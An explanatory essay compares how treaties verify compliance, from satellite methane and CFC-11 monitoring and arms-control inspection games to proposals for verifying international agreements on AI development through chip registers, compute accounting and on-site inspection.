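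In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Lu Shen and colleagues used 22 months of data from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, to estimate that oil and gas emit about 63 million tonnes of methane a year worldwide, 30 per cent more than governments had reported. The gap is about 14 million tonnes and the uncertainty in the satellite estimate is about 12 million, so governments probably under-reported, but the amount is far from settled. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, said in 2022 that methane emissions from the whole energy sector, including coal, were 70 per cent above official figures. Its latest estimate for oil, gas and coal is 124 million tonnes a year, with no sign of a decline, according to Hindustan Times' *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained at record high levels in 2025* (2026).

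The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellite images of plumes to alert governments and companies to large leaks. It had issued more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that only 13 per cent of alerts lead to any response. The figure was about 1 per cent in 2024.

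Response rates vary widely between countries. By November, 13 countries were responding to at least 80 per cent of their alerts, including nine that responded to all of them, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). UNEP's 2030 target for the countries it helps is 80 per cent. A response is only a first step, and UNEP has confirmed action on just 46 major sources. Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would understate the repair rate, because one leaking site can trigger many alerts, but most alerts have not led to a repair.

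Differences in the law help explain why the response to methane alerts has been weak, while CFC-11 emissions fell within about a year of the first paper. Producing CFC-11 was banned outright, and the Chinese government had its own law to enforce against the producers. The Paris Agreement does not forbid companies to leak methane, and a government can ignore an alert without breaking any international commitment.

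### Why the discrepancy comes before the culprit

Winds mix a long-lived gas through a hemisphere within months, so a flask of air from a remote island contains gas from thousands of sources. This makes it useful for estimating the global total but almost useless for finding any one source. Scientists can account for the gas entering and leaving the atmosphere worldwide with a few dozen stations, because large-scale changes are detectable. To do the same for one country, they also have to know how much gas the wind carried in and out across its border.

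Air measurements can locate a source only while its plume is still distinct, which requires a downwind station and good weather records. A sample of well-mixed air gives neither direction nor distance, whereas even a single seismic station gave a rough estimate of both for the disputed tremor near Lop Nor. Tracing the CFC-11 emissions took a different kind of evidence at each step. Remote stations detected the global rise, nearby stations identified the provinces, and people asking questions in factories identified the industry.

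Satellites that photograph methane plumes can show which compressor or landfill is leaking before anyone knows the national total. But an image captures only a moment, and the total released depends on how long the leak lasts. A leak of 10 tonnes an hour releases 10 tonnes if a worker closes the valve after an hour, and 87,600 tonnes if it continues all year. To learn the duration, someone has to ask the operator or wait for more images. Clouds also block the view, and small leaks do not show up.

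### What each method corrects in the other

| Gas | Official figures | Measurements of the air | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, after 2012 | Almost no production | Emissions up by about 13,000 tonnes a year | Secret production, much of it in eastern China |
| Methane from oil and gas, 2018–2020 | About 48 million tonnes a year | About 63 million tonnes a year | Large leaks that average rates miss |
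| HFC-134a in Britain, 2010 | Almost twice the measured amount | About half the official figure | A wrong assumption about car air conditioners |

A gap between reported emissions and air measurements does not necessarily mean that a country is cheating. In a 2016 study, Daniel Say and colleagues found that Britain's reported emissions of HFC-134a, a refrigerant and powerful greenhouse gas, were almost twice what air measurements implied. They traced much of the excess to an assumption about how often garages refill car air conditioners.

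Scientists also need the reports to interpret measurements of the air. They could call the rise in CFC-11 suspicious only because they had used governments' reports of decades of past production to estimate how much gas remained in old foam and how fast it should leak. Those estimates are still uncertain. Montzka and colleagues extrapolated from past leakage in different ways and put the unexplained emissions in 2019 at anywhere from 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes. Some of that may be leaking from illegal foam made earlier, so air measurements alone cannot show whether secret production had completely stopped.

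Methane maps have a similar weakness. A satellite may find more methane than expected over a region that has gas wells, cattle and wetlands, but the molecules are the same whichever source they came from. Scientists usually divide the total among the sources using an inventory of where the wells and cattle are. If the inventory leaves out a gas field, they may attribute its methane to the cattle.

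For carbon dioxide, countries' reports are usually better evidence than measurements of the air. CFC-11 has no natural sources, but plants, soils and oceans release roughly 20 times as much carbon dioxide each year as people do by burning fossil fuels, and absorb slightly more than they release. A country could therefore under-report its coal use by a tenth without the discrepancy being clear from the global average concentration. Reviewers with its fuel sales, customs records and power station accounts would be more likely to notice.

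## What decides which method a treaty uses

The methods a treaty can use depend partly on what it limits. A seismometer can record a nuclear explosion from another continent, but no instrument can count the warheads inside a missile from that distance. Negotiators choose among the workable methods according to how tempting it is to cheat, what else inspectors would learn, and who has the power to insist on a method. Political scientists disagree about which of these matters most.

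### How likely detection must be

The simplest theory treats verification as a game between a government and its inspectors. Suppose the government gains b if it cheats undetected, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gains nothing if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)b − pc

The government does no better by cheating if this is zero or less, which means that

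p ≥ b/(b + c)

If the gain from cheating (b) is 2 and the penalty (c) is 8, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 8 and the penalty is 2, the chance must be 80 per cent. The IAEA usually aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. A 20 per cent chance deters a government only if the penalty is at least four times the gain, while a 90 per cent chance is enough even if the penalty is only a ninth of the gain.

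The penalty for cheating depends on what other governments do after inspectors report a violation. Suppose a state that is caught would lose 8 if the Security Council acted and nothing otherwise. If there is an even chance of a veto, the expected penalty falls to 4, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Inspection therefore has to be more intrusive when enforcement is weak.

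In the full game, the inspectors also decide how often to visit. Suppose a visit costs them 1, always finds a violation if there is one, and is worth 20 to them when it finds one. If they visit all the time, the government doesn't cheat and the visits seem a waste of money. If they stop, the government gains by cheating again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. With b at 2 and c at 8, inspectors visit 20 per cent of the time and the government cheats 5 per cent of the time, which makes the average visit worth exactly what it costs. A harsher penalty would reduce the number of visits but not the amount of cheating.

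The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that inspectors do better if they can commit in advance to a rate of inspection. If they commit to visiting slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, the government's best choice is always to comply. A treaty that fixes the rate can provide this commitment, but only if its members pay for the visits. This is one reason members' unpaid contributions to the OPCW matter.

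### What else inspectors would learn

In this game, more inspection burdens only the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the burden on the host matters much more, because access that shows whether a state is arming can also show its rival where to attack. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

Their model has two governments, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. If the small discount for future gains is left out, the potential cheat complies when

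[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects it first, S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from a finished weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the government forfeits its reward if monitors catch it or if it finishes the weapon and everyone can see it.

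Suppose λ is 10 per cent a month, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitors then need a 33 per cent chance of detecting the work each month. If the government could arm faster, so that λ was 20 per cent, they would need a chance of about 88 per cent. So a ban on something a state can build quickly needs closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because it can expose the host's defences. Suppose that any access giving more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. Governments could then agree on a chance of detection between 33 and 60 per cent in the slower case, but no level would satisfy both of them in the faster case. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, the model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

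The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspectors, because shipyards took years to build them in the open and spies could follow the work. Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but these were harder to verify because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how few weapons it had. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

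Iraq in the 1990s was a much harder case. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show Iraqi officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

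The recordings are good evidence for why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war of 2003 would not have happened without the trade-off. This is less convincing, because Iraq opened its sites in late 2002, inspectors found no evidence for the main nuclear claims, and the invasion still went ahead.

An international organisation can reduce the trade-off by collecting the information itself and telling members only whether a state complied. This works only if the host believes that the inspectors won't pass on anything else, and the CIA's activities in Iraq gave later hosts reason to doubt that.

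### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Governments face this trade-off more with some technologies than with others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Monitors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

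They applied these two tests to 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Governments could agree with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Governments relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
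| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Governments accepted intrusive inspections or narrower bans. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost every attempt at agreement failed. |

Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit included no verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration acknowledged that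 inspections might help but considered the loss of secrets unacceptable.

Nuclear plants also look much the same whether they are used for power or for bombs, but inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology. But they also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

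The two theories explain the first US–Soviet missile limits differently. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. But military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, which made them hard to tell apart. By 1971, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger rockets into space from separate sites, so analysts could distinguish them. Analysts still needed satellites to see the silos, so better satellites and the separation of military and space launches probably both mattered.

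In five of the 29 cases, Vaynman and Volpe could not separate the effect of technology from other causes, so those cases neither support nor contradict their theory. They also classified the technologies themselves, knowing which negotiations had succeeded. However, they left out technologies such as microprocessors, which nobody had seriously tried to limit, even though including them would have made the theory look better.

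### Whether victims notice

Both theories were designed for weapons treaties, where a government usually has to look for violations itself. Under other treaties, the victims may report them first. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) argues that who does the monitoring depends on whether victims can easily detect a breach and whether their own governments share their interests.

Trade is the simplest example. If a country charges an illegal tariff, foreign exporters notice and ask their own government to complain, so the World Trade Organization does not need inspectors in every port. Workers also notice when an employer breaks labour rules, but their own government may have allowed it. Trade unions can bypass that government by submitting complaints to the International Labour Organization. Ma (2025) argues in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* that monitoring improves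 compliance more when such outside groups can take part, because they help the organisation check what governments claim.

People can't feel CFC-11 destroying ozone or trace a case of skin cancer to a particular factory, so someone has to measure the gas. The possible victims of a secret bomb also learn of it too late. But in Syria, the victims of chemical attacks supplied the first evidence, though they had no formal role in the treaty. Whether victims can detect a violation is a better predictor of who will raise the alarm than of which instrument or procedure will confirm it.

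In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) treats information as something governments create treaties to produce, and he expects governments to design each treaty around the problem they face. An honest government may want inspections because it cannot otherwise prove its honesty. West Germany was in this position. Bothe says the same of Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which accepted safeguards after giving up their nuclear options.

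### What large samples of treaties show

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos tested whether governments tailor treaties to the problems they address, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations treaty collection. She found that governments were more likely to provide for monitoring when they were unsure how others would behave. Governments therefore seem to fit treaties to the problem to some extent, though researchers have to judge from each treaty's history how uncertain its members were.

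Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, coded nearly 200 treaties by how they supply information and called the results of the statistical tests preliminary. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) covers only arms control but goes back further, counting about 225 agreements since 1713. They range from agreements with extensive inspections to ones that rely on governments' own reports.

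These collections share the weakness of containing only agreements that governments reached. Suppose negotiators start 100 sets of talks. In 60 they need no inspectors, and they sign 30 treaties. In the other 40 they need inspectors, and they sign only four treaties because they can't agree on access in the rest. A researcher who found inspections in only 12 per cent of the 34 treaties might conclude that governments seldom need them. The data would omit the 36 failures over access, like the 1963 talks on a complete test ban. Case studies of failed talks are therefore better evidence of why governments reject inspections, even though there are far fewer of them.

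### Eight regimes and five factors

The theories suggest five factors that should affect the choice of method. The entries below are judgements based on the regimes' rules and records.

| Regime and main method | What is checked | Signal at a distance | Intrusion that members accept | Overlap with civilian activity | Harm from late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT: remote monitoring | Explosions | Strong, except for very small tests | Low; searches only on request | Small; mainly mining blasts | Moderate |
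| IAEA safeguards: inspection | Nuclear material | Weak; buildings are visible, their contents are not | High at declared sites | High, but within one industry | Very high; a bomb may be weeks away |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: inspection | Weapons and listed chemicals | Weak | Moderate | Very high | High |
| New START: inspection and satellites | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Strong for silos, absent for warheads | High, within quotas | Almost none | Moderate; both sides kept large arsenals |
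| Biological Weapons Convention: no routine checks | Microbes, toxins and their purpose | Almost none | Very low | Very high | High |
| FATF: peer review | Laws and how officials apply them | Laws are public; laundering is hidden | Moderate; interviews and records | Complete; the same banks serve everyone | Gradual |
| Montreal Protocol: national reports | Production and trade of chemicals | Strong, but delayed | Low | High | Gradual, but lasting decades |
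| Paris Agreement: national reports and expert review | Emissions and progress on pledges | Good for large methane leaks, poor for national carbon dioxide | Low | Complete | Gradual |

The method depends most on how well an activity can be detected from a distance. Where it can be detected easily, governments rarely let inspectors in for the same purpose. Under New START, for example, the parties used satellites to monitor silos and inspectors to check warheads. Where remote detection is impossible, governments need inspectors or have to trust each other's reports.

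Peer review works only where detecting a violation a year or more late would not be disastrous. It would be a poor way to guard plutonium, because a team that visits every few years could arrive long after someone had made a bomb.

The harm that late detection could cause only partly explains which method a treaty uses. It helps determine how often IAEA inspectors visit a store of plutonium, but it cannot explain why they are allowed in, since nobody inspects for secret biological weapons, which could also do enormous harm. The ability to detect violations remotely does not fully explain the choice either. Instruments can detect the gases banned by the Montreal Protocol from far away, yet its members rely on national reports.

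Eight regimes are too few to test five factors properly. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and eight regimes could cover at most a quarter of them. Someone who knows the outcomes can easily find a factor to explain each one, so the cases that fit badly are especially useful.

### The missing biological inspectors

The biological convention had a strong case for inspection, because a weapons programme could kill huge numbers of people and outsiders can see almost nothing of it. According to the theories, it has no inspectors because access would burden companies that use the same equipment as a weapons programme and have secrets to protect. Bothe, who describes the convention as relying on the "principle of hope", adds that nobody can fully list the dangerous materials in advance because the science keeps changing. The chemical convention starts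 from such lists.

But the chemical industry has secrets too, and governments did agree to inspect it. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, with civilian counterparts throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as having few military uses and modern biotechnology as having many. Much of their explanation of why only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors depends on that classification.

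A simpler explanation for the original treaty is that its negotiators in effect set the level of inspection by how tempted one side, the United States, was to cheat. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. In the inspection game, this means b is very small, so even weak verification looks good enough. Soviet leaders evidently saw a much larger gain, since they expanded their programme after signing the treaty.

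The later attempt to add inspectors met opposition that had less to do with biology. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks cites disputes over commercial secrets, biological defence and export controls. American chemical companies had helped shape the chemical convention and lobbied for its approval, while drug companies opposed the biological protocol. The protocol might have survived with similar support from industry, though the British trials suggest its inspectors would still have needed wide access to understand a plant's work.

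### The Soviet change of policy in 1987

For decades, Soviet leaders had treated foreign inspection as espionage. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, they agreed to let other countries inspect large military exercises on Soviet territory at short notice, with no right to refuse. In December 1987, they signed the INF Treaty, which brought American inspectors to Votkinsk.

The missiles were still hard to track by satellite because they were small and mobile. In the 1980–83 talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. By 1987, according to the memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the army but would not weaken the country.

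American officials, meanwhile, became less keen on their own proposal because they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections. The United States then proposed the more limited system of gate checks and a missile sensor that inspectors later used at Votkinsk.

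This new procedure made agreement easier, but the political decision came before the technology worked. The Soviet Union had already accepted inspectors at Stockholm, where they needed little more than vehicles, aircraft and binoculars. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk began operating only in 1990, more than two years after the leaders signed the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as support for their theory because both governments came to believe that inspection was less dangerous than they had thought. That is consistent with the records, but it does not explain why the governments changed their minds. If the danger of inspection is whatever leaders believe it to be, one can explain any agreement afterwards by saying they thought the danger was small. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence of what leaders believed before the decision, which the Politburo records partly provide.

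Vaynman has since proposed that governments can become willing to take the risk when political upheaval in a rival country makes its intentions harder to read. A government that was sure its rival would cheat may now think an agreement is worth trying if it includes close monitoring. Governments that used to trust each other informally may want a written agreement with light monitoring, in case things change.

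For example, suppose a closely monitored agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival is honest and −4 if the rival cheats. If there is a 90 per cent chance of cheating, the agreement is worth −2.6 on average. If a new leader lowers that chance to 60 per cent, the average rises to 1.6, even though cheating is still more likely than not. If weaker monitoring changed the −4 to −20, the average would be −8 at the same 60 per cent chance.

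In 1987 both sides faced uncertainty. Gorbachev was still a new leader, and his advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran. On 10 September, Reagan's officials argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere. An explanation based on political upheaval fits the timing better than one based on missiles alone, but it can only be partial, because leaders change far more often than rivals sign arms agreements.

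### Bargaining power and habit

A more sceptical view is that powerful states choose the checks that suit them and diplomats copy the rest from earlier treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government seeking advantage will prefer checks that expose its rival more than itself. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* adds that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement that technology cannot settle. War on the Rocks points out that the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections involved such a judgement.

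Power helps decide which countries have to accept inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards in every member country except the five it recognises as nuclear powers. The victors imposed the most intrusive inspections on Germany after 1918 and on Iraq after 1991. Bothe considers the Iraqi system unacceptable as a general rule, and no group of equals has adopted anything like it. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated as equals, they gave each other the same rights and limited inspectors to agreed places.

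There is also good evidence that drafters copy methods from earlier treaties. According to Bothe, IAEA safeguards set an example for later treaties, and the drafters of the CTBT and the biological protocol borrowed heavily from the chemical convention. They reused its executive council, its inspections on request and its rules on managed access.

The CTBT's drafters did not copy the routine inspections at the centre of the chemical convention, because they had no declared plants to visit and seismometers could do most of the monitoring from a distance. Habit and power can explain much about who is inspected and under what rules, but the physical differences between a bomb test and a chemical plant better explain why the same diplomatic tradition produced a network of sensors for explosions and a corps of inspectors for chemicals.

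## Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI

No treaty yet lets foreign inspectors check how a country develops AI. China and the United States are arranging a dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify such agreements.

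Most proposals start from how companies build AI. To train a model, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. Developers have made models more capable partly by using more computing power, and chips are easier to find and count than software.

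### What an agreement could cover

An agreement could limit how many AI chips a country has, how much compute it uses to train a model, or what people do with the model afterwards. It could also ban models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or require developers to follow safety procedures. The table applies to these options the factors that explain the choice of verification method in other treaties. Its entries are judgements, because no AI treaty has tested them.

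| Object of the check | Signal at a distance | Secrets at risk | When a finding is needed | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings | Strong for large data centres, weak for small groups of chips | Size and location of computing capacity | Within weeks or months | Declarations, inspections and cameras |
| Size of a training run | Power use shows activity but not its purpose | Code, data and training methods | Within days or weeks | Continuous monitoring inside data centres |
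| Use of a model | Almost none | Users' data; military and intelligence work | Within hours or days | Continuous records wherever the model runs |
| Dangerous capabilities | None, unless the model is public | The model itself and ways to misuse it | Before release | Tests on a model that inspectors can identify |
| A developer's safety practice | Published policies | Internal procedures | Within months or years | Peer review with interviews and documents |

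Chips have the most in common with the missiles that New START limited, because they are physical objects that can carry unique identifiers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced chips. Inspectors could monitor what leaves those plants, as Americans did at the Votkinsk missile plant, and track each chip to a data centre.

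Training and inference are much harder to check. A data centre draws power and gives off heat whether it is training a banned model or running a legal one, so inspectors need information from inside, where companies and armed forces keep secrets unrelated to the treaty. In Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of military technologies, governments almost always failed to agree when a technology had many other uses and its military and civilian forms looked alike.

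Tests for dangerous capabilities work only if inspectors have the right model. A host could hand over a weakened version, much as technicians in the 1967 American field test made a spectrometer measure a hidden sample. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a test of the right model may not show whether it is dangerous.

Safety practice suits peer review because reviewers can see much of it, including testing teams, procedures for withdrawing faulty models and records of past incidents. Experts from other countries could rate these the way FATF assessors rate bank supervision, but they would be unlikely to discover a secret training run.

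### Why a yearly visit would be too late

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. A company breaks the ban with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of the H100, a widely used chip made by Nvidia. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

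or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes about 289 days. A yearly visit could miss either run completely. If inspectors came on one random day in the year, they would have an 8 per cent chance of arriving during the shorter run and a 79 per cent chance of arriving during the longer one.

A lower limit makes the problem harder, because a banned run finishes sooner. The last column uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in a draft treaty published in 2025.

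| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 128 | 62 years | 7 months |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years |

Inspectors who arrive late would also find little physical evidence. Uranium leaves particles behind, but a chip looks the same before and after a banned calculation, and the operator can delete the logs. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips do and lets others verify the record, until the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned calculation.

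In a year, 100,000 chips could complete 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. To show that they had not completed even one, the operator would have to account for about 92 per cent of the chips' time. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure would be 99.92 per cent. Chips in a large data centre are likely to be idle or broken for more than the remaining 0.08 per cent of the time, so inspectors would also have to confirm which chips were doing nothing.

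### Counting chips and limiting their connections

Baker's 2023 paper mainly examined precedents from nuclear arms control. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that governments prepared for it. For example, they could set up a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly once they wanted a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart worked out many of the procedures. In their simplest scheme, countries declare which data centres hold AI chips and keep a register of the chips. International inspectors visit, check a random sample against the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. This reveals where a country's computing power is without revealing its code. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the register and the inspections in less than a year if they wanted to.

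Inspectors could also check a chip's location without access to the building that houses it. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be no more than 150 km from the server. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could have another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years to develop.

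In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar proposes measures that could be in place in about a year. They are meant to help the United States enforce its own export controls, so they would not show China how many chips the United States has.

To check for large training runs, Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, while a chip that answers questions in writing sends out only text. An operator could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the networking equipment and watch it on camera, without seeing any code. This would require only minor changes to existing technology.

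By the calculation above, one such group would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven months to reach 10²⁴. A strict treaty would therefore need smaller groups or extra checks. Slow connections could also prevent legal uses such as generating video. Researchers may also find ways to train models with less communication.

Inspectors could learn more by repeating part of the declared work on other computers and comparing the results. An operator that claimed to be running an old model would have trouble producing matching results if it had been training a new one. But this requires the code and often the weights, which may be among the most valuable secrets a country has. Inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trusted to report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They conclude that governments could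 probably verify many agreements fairly soon if they allowed enough physical access, but that most of the less intrusive methods need years of development.

### Six layers of evidence

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification scheme that draws on the literature and interviews with 18 experts. The paper had not been through formal peer review. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Operators would declare their models, data and code, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work was genuine, that it accounted for all activity in known data centres, and that nobody was using hidden chips.

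Evidence would come from six sources:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips did
- devices on the network cables, which would compare the traffic between chips with the declared work
- sensors outside the chips, for example power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Suppose power meters show enough activity for 100 units of computing, but an operator's declared work accounts for only 80. Inspectors would ask about the other 20. The operator might reply that inefficient software wasted the power, so inspectors would also need to know how much power well-written software would use for the same work. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

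If each of the six layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but three of them depend heavily on people's willingness to talk. A government that frightened its engineers into silence could weaken all three at once. If only the other three still worked, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 12.5 per cent.

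Those three are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power, particularly if the same tools could enforce the rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

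The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a similar timeline. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most intrusive system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that an AI much better than humans at all mental tasks could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop development of such an AI, possibly for decades.

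The proposal bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who can examine the code and training data under supervision. Developers may use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

One proposal would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these chips and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

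Scher and colleagues believe this proposal would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. It relies on on-site inspectors because the researchers distrust remote monitoring. They estimate that chip features secure enough to replace the inspectors are two to five years away.

Finding undeclared chips would be the hardest task. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 secret chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in 29 days, so a violation on that scale might go undetected.

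Challenge inspections are supposed to help close this gap. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state cannot block a request on its own. The draft encourages both governments to use their own intelligence, and a veto would look suspicious, but the veto would still keep inspectors out of the suspected site.

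### Claims that both countries could check

Chinese and Western researchers worked together on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They ask how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. For example, "this company is careful" is too vague to check, but inspectors could check the claim that a particular model passed a particular test before its release, and that claim would then serve as the declaration.

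Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Judging by the names, the first relies on people with access to a developer, the second on mathematical evidence about a model, and the third on monitoring equipment in chips or data centres. If so, the choice of approach would also determine who does the checking and how much they learn. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. Trust would matter for any monitoring device, because a government would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw in one designed by its rival alone.

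In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. One simple tool is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If a developer gives inspectors a model's fingerprint before a test, the inspectors can later check that the developer is running the same model, because almost any change to the file would produce a different code. The fingerprint gives no information about any other model the developer may have.

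### What monitoring would give away

Better monitoring could make an agreement less attractive to the country under inspection. An article in War on the Rocks considers a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Even if inspectors received only short certificates of compliance, the timing of the certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine such details with satellite images and hiring data, then analyse them again years later with better AI.

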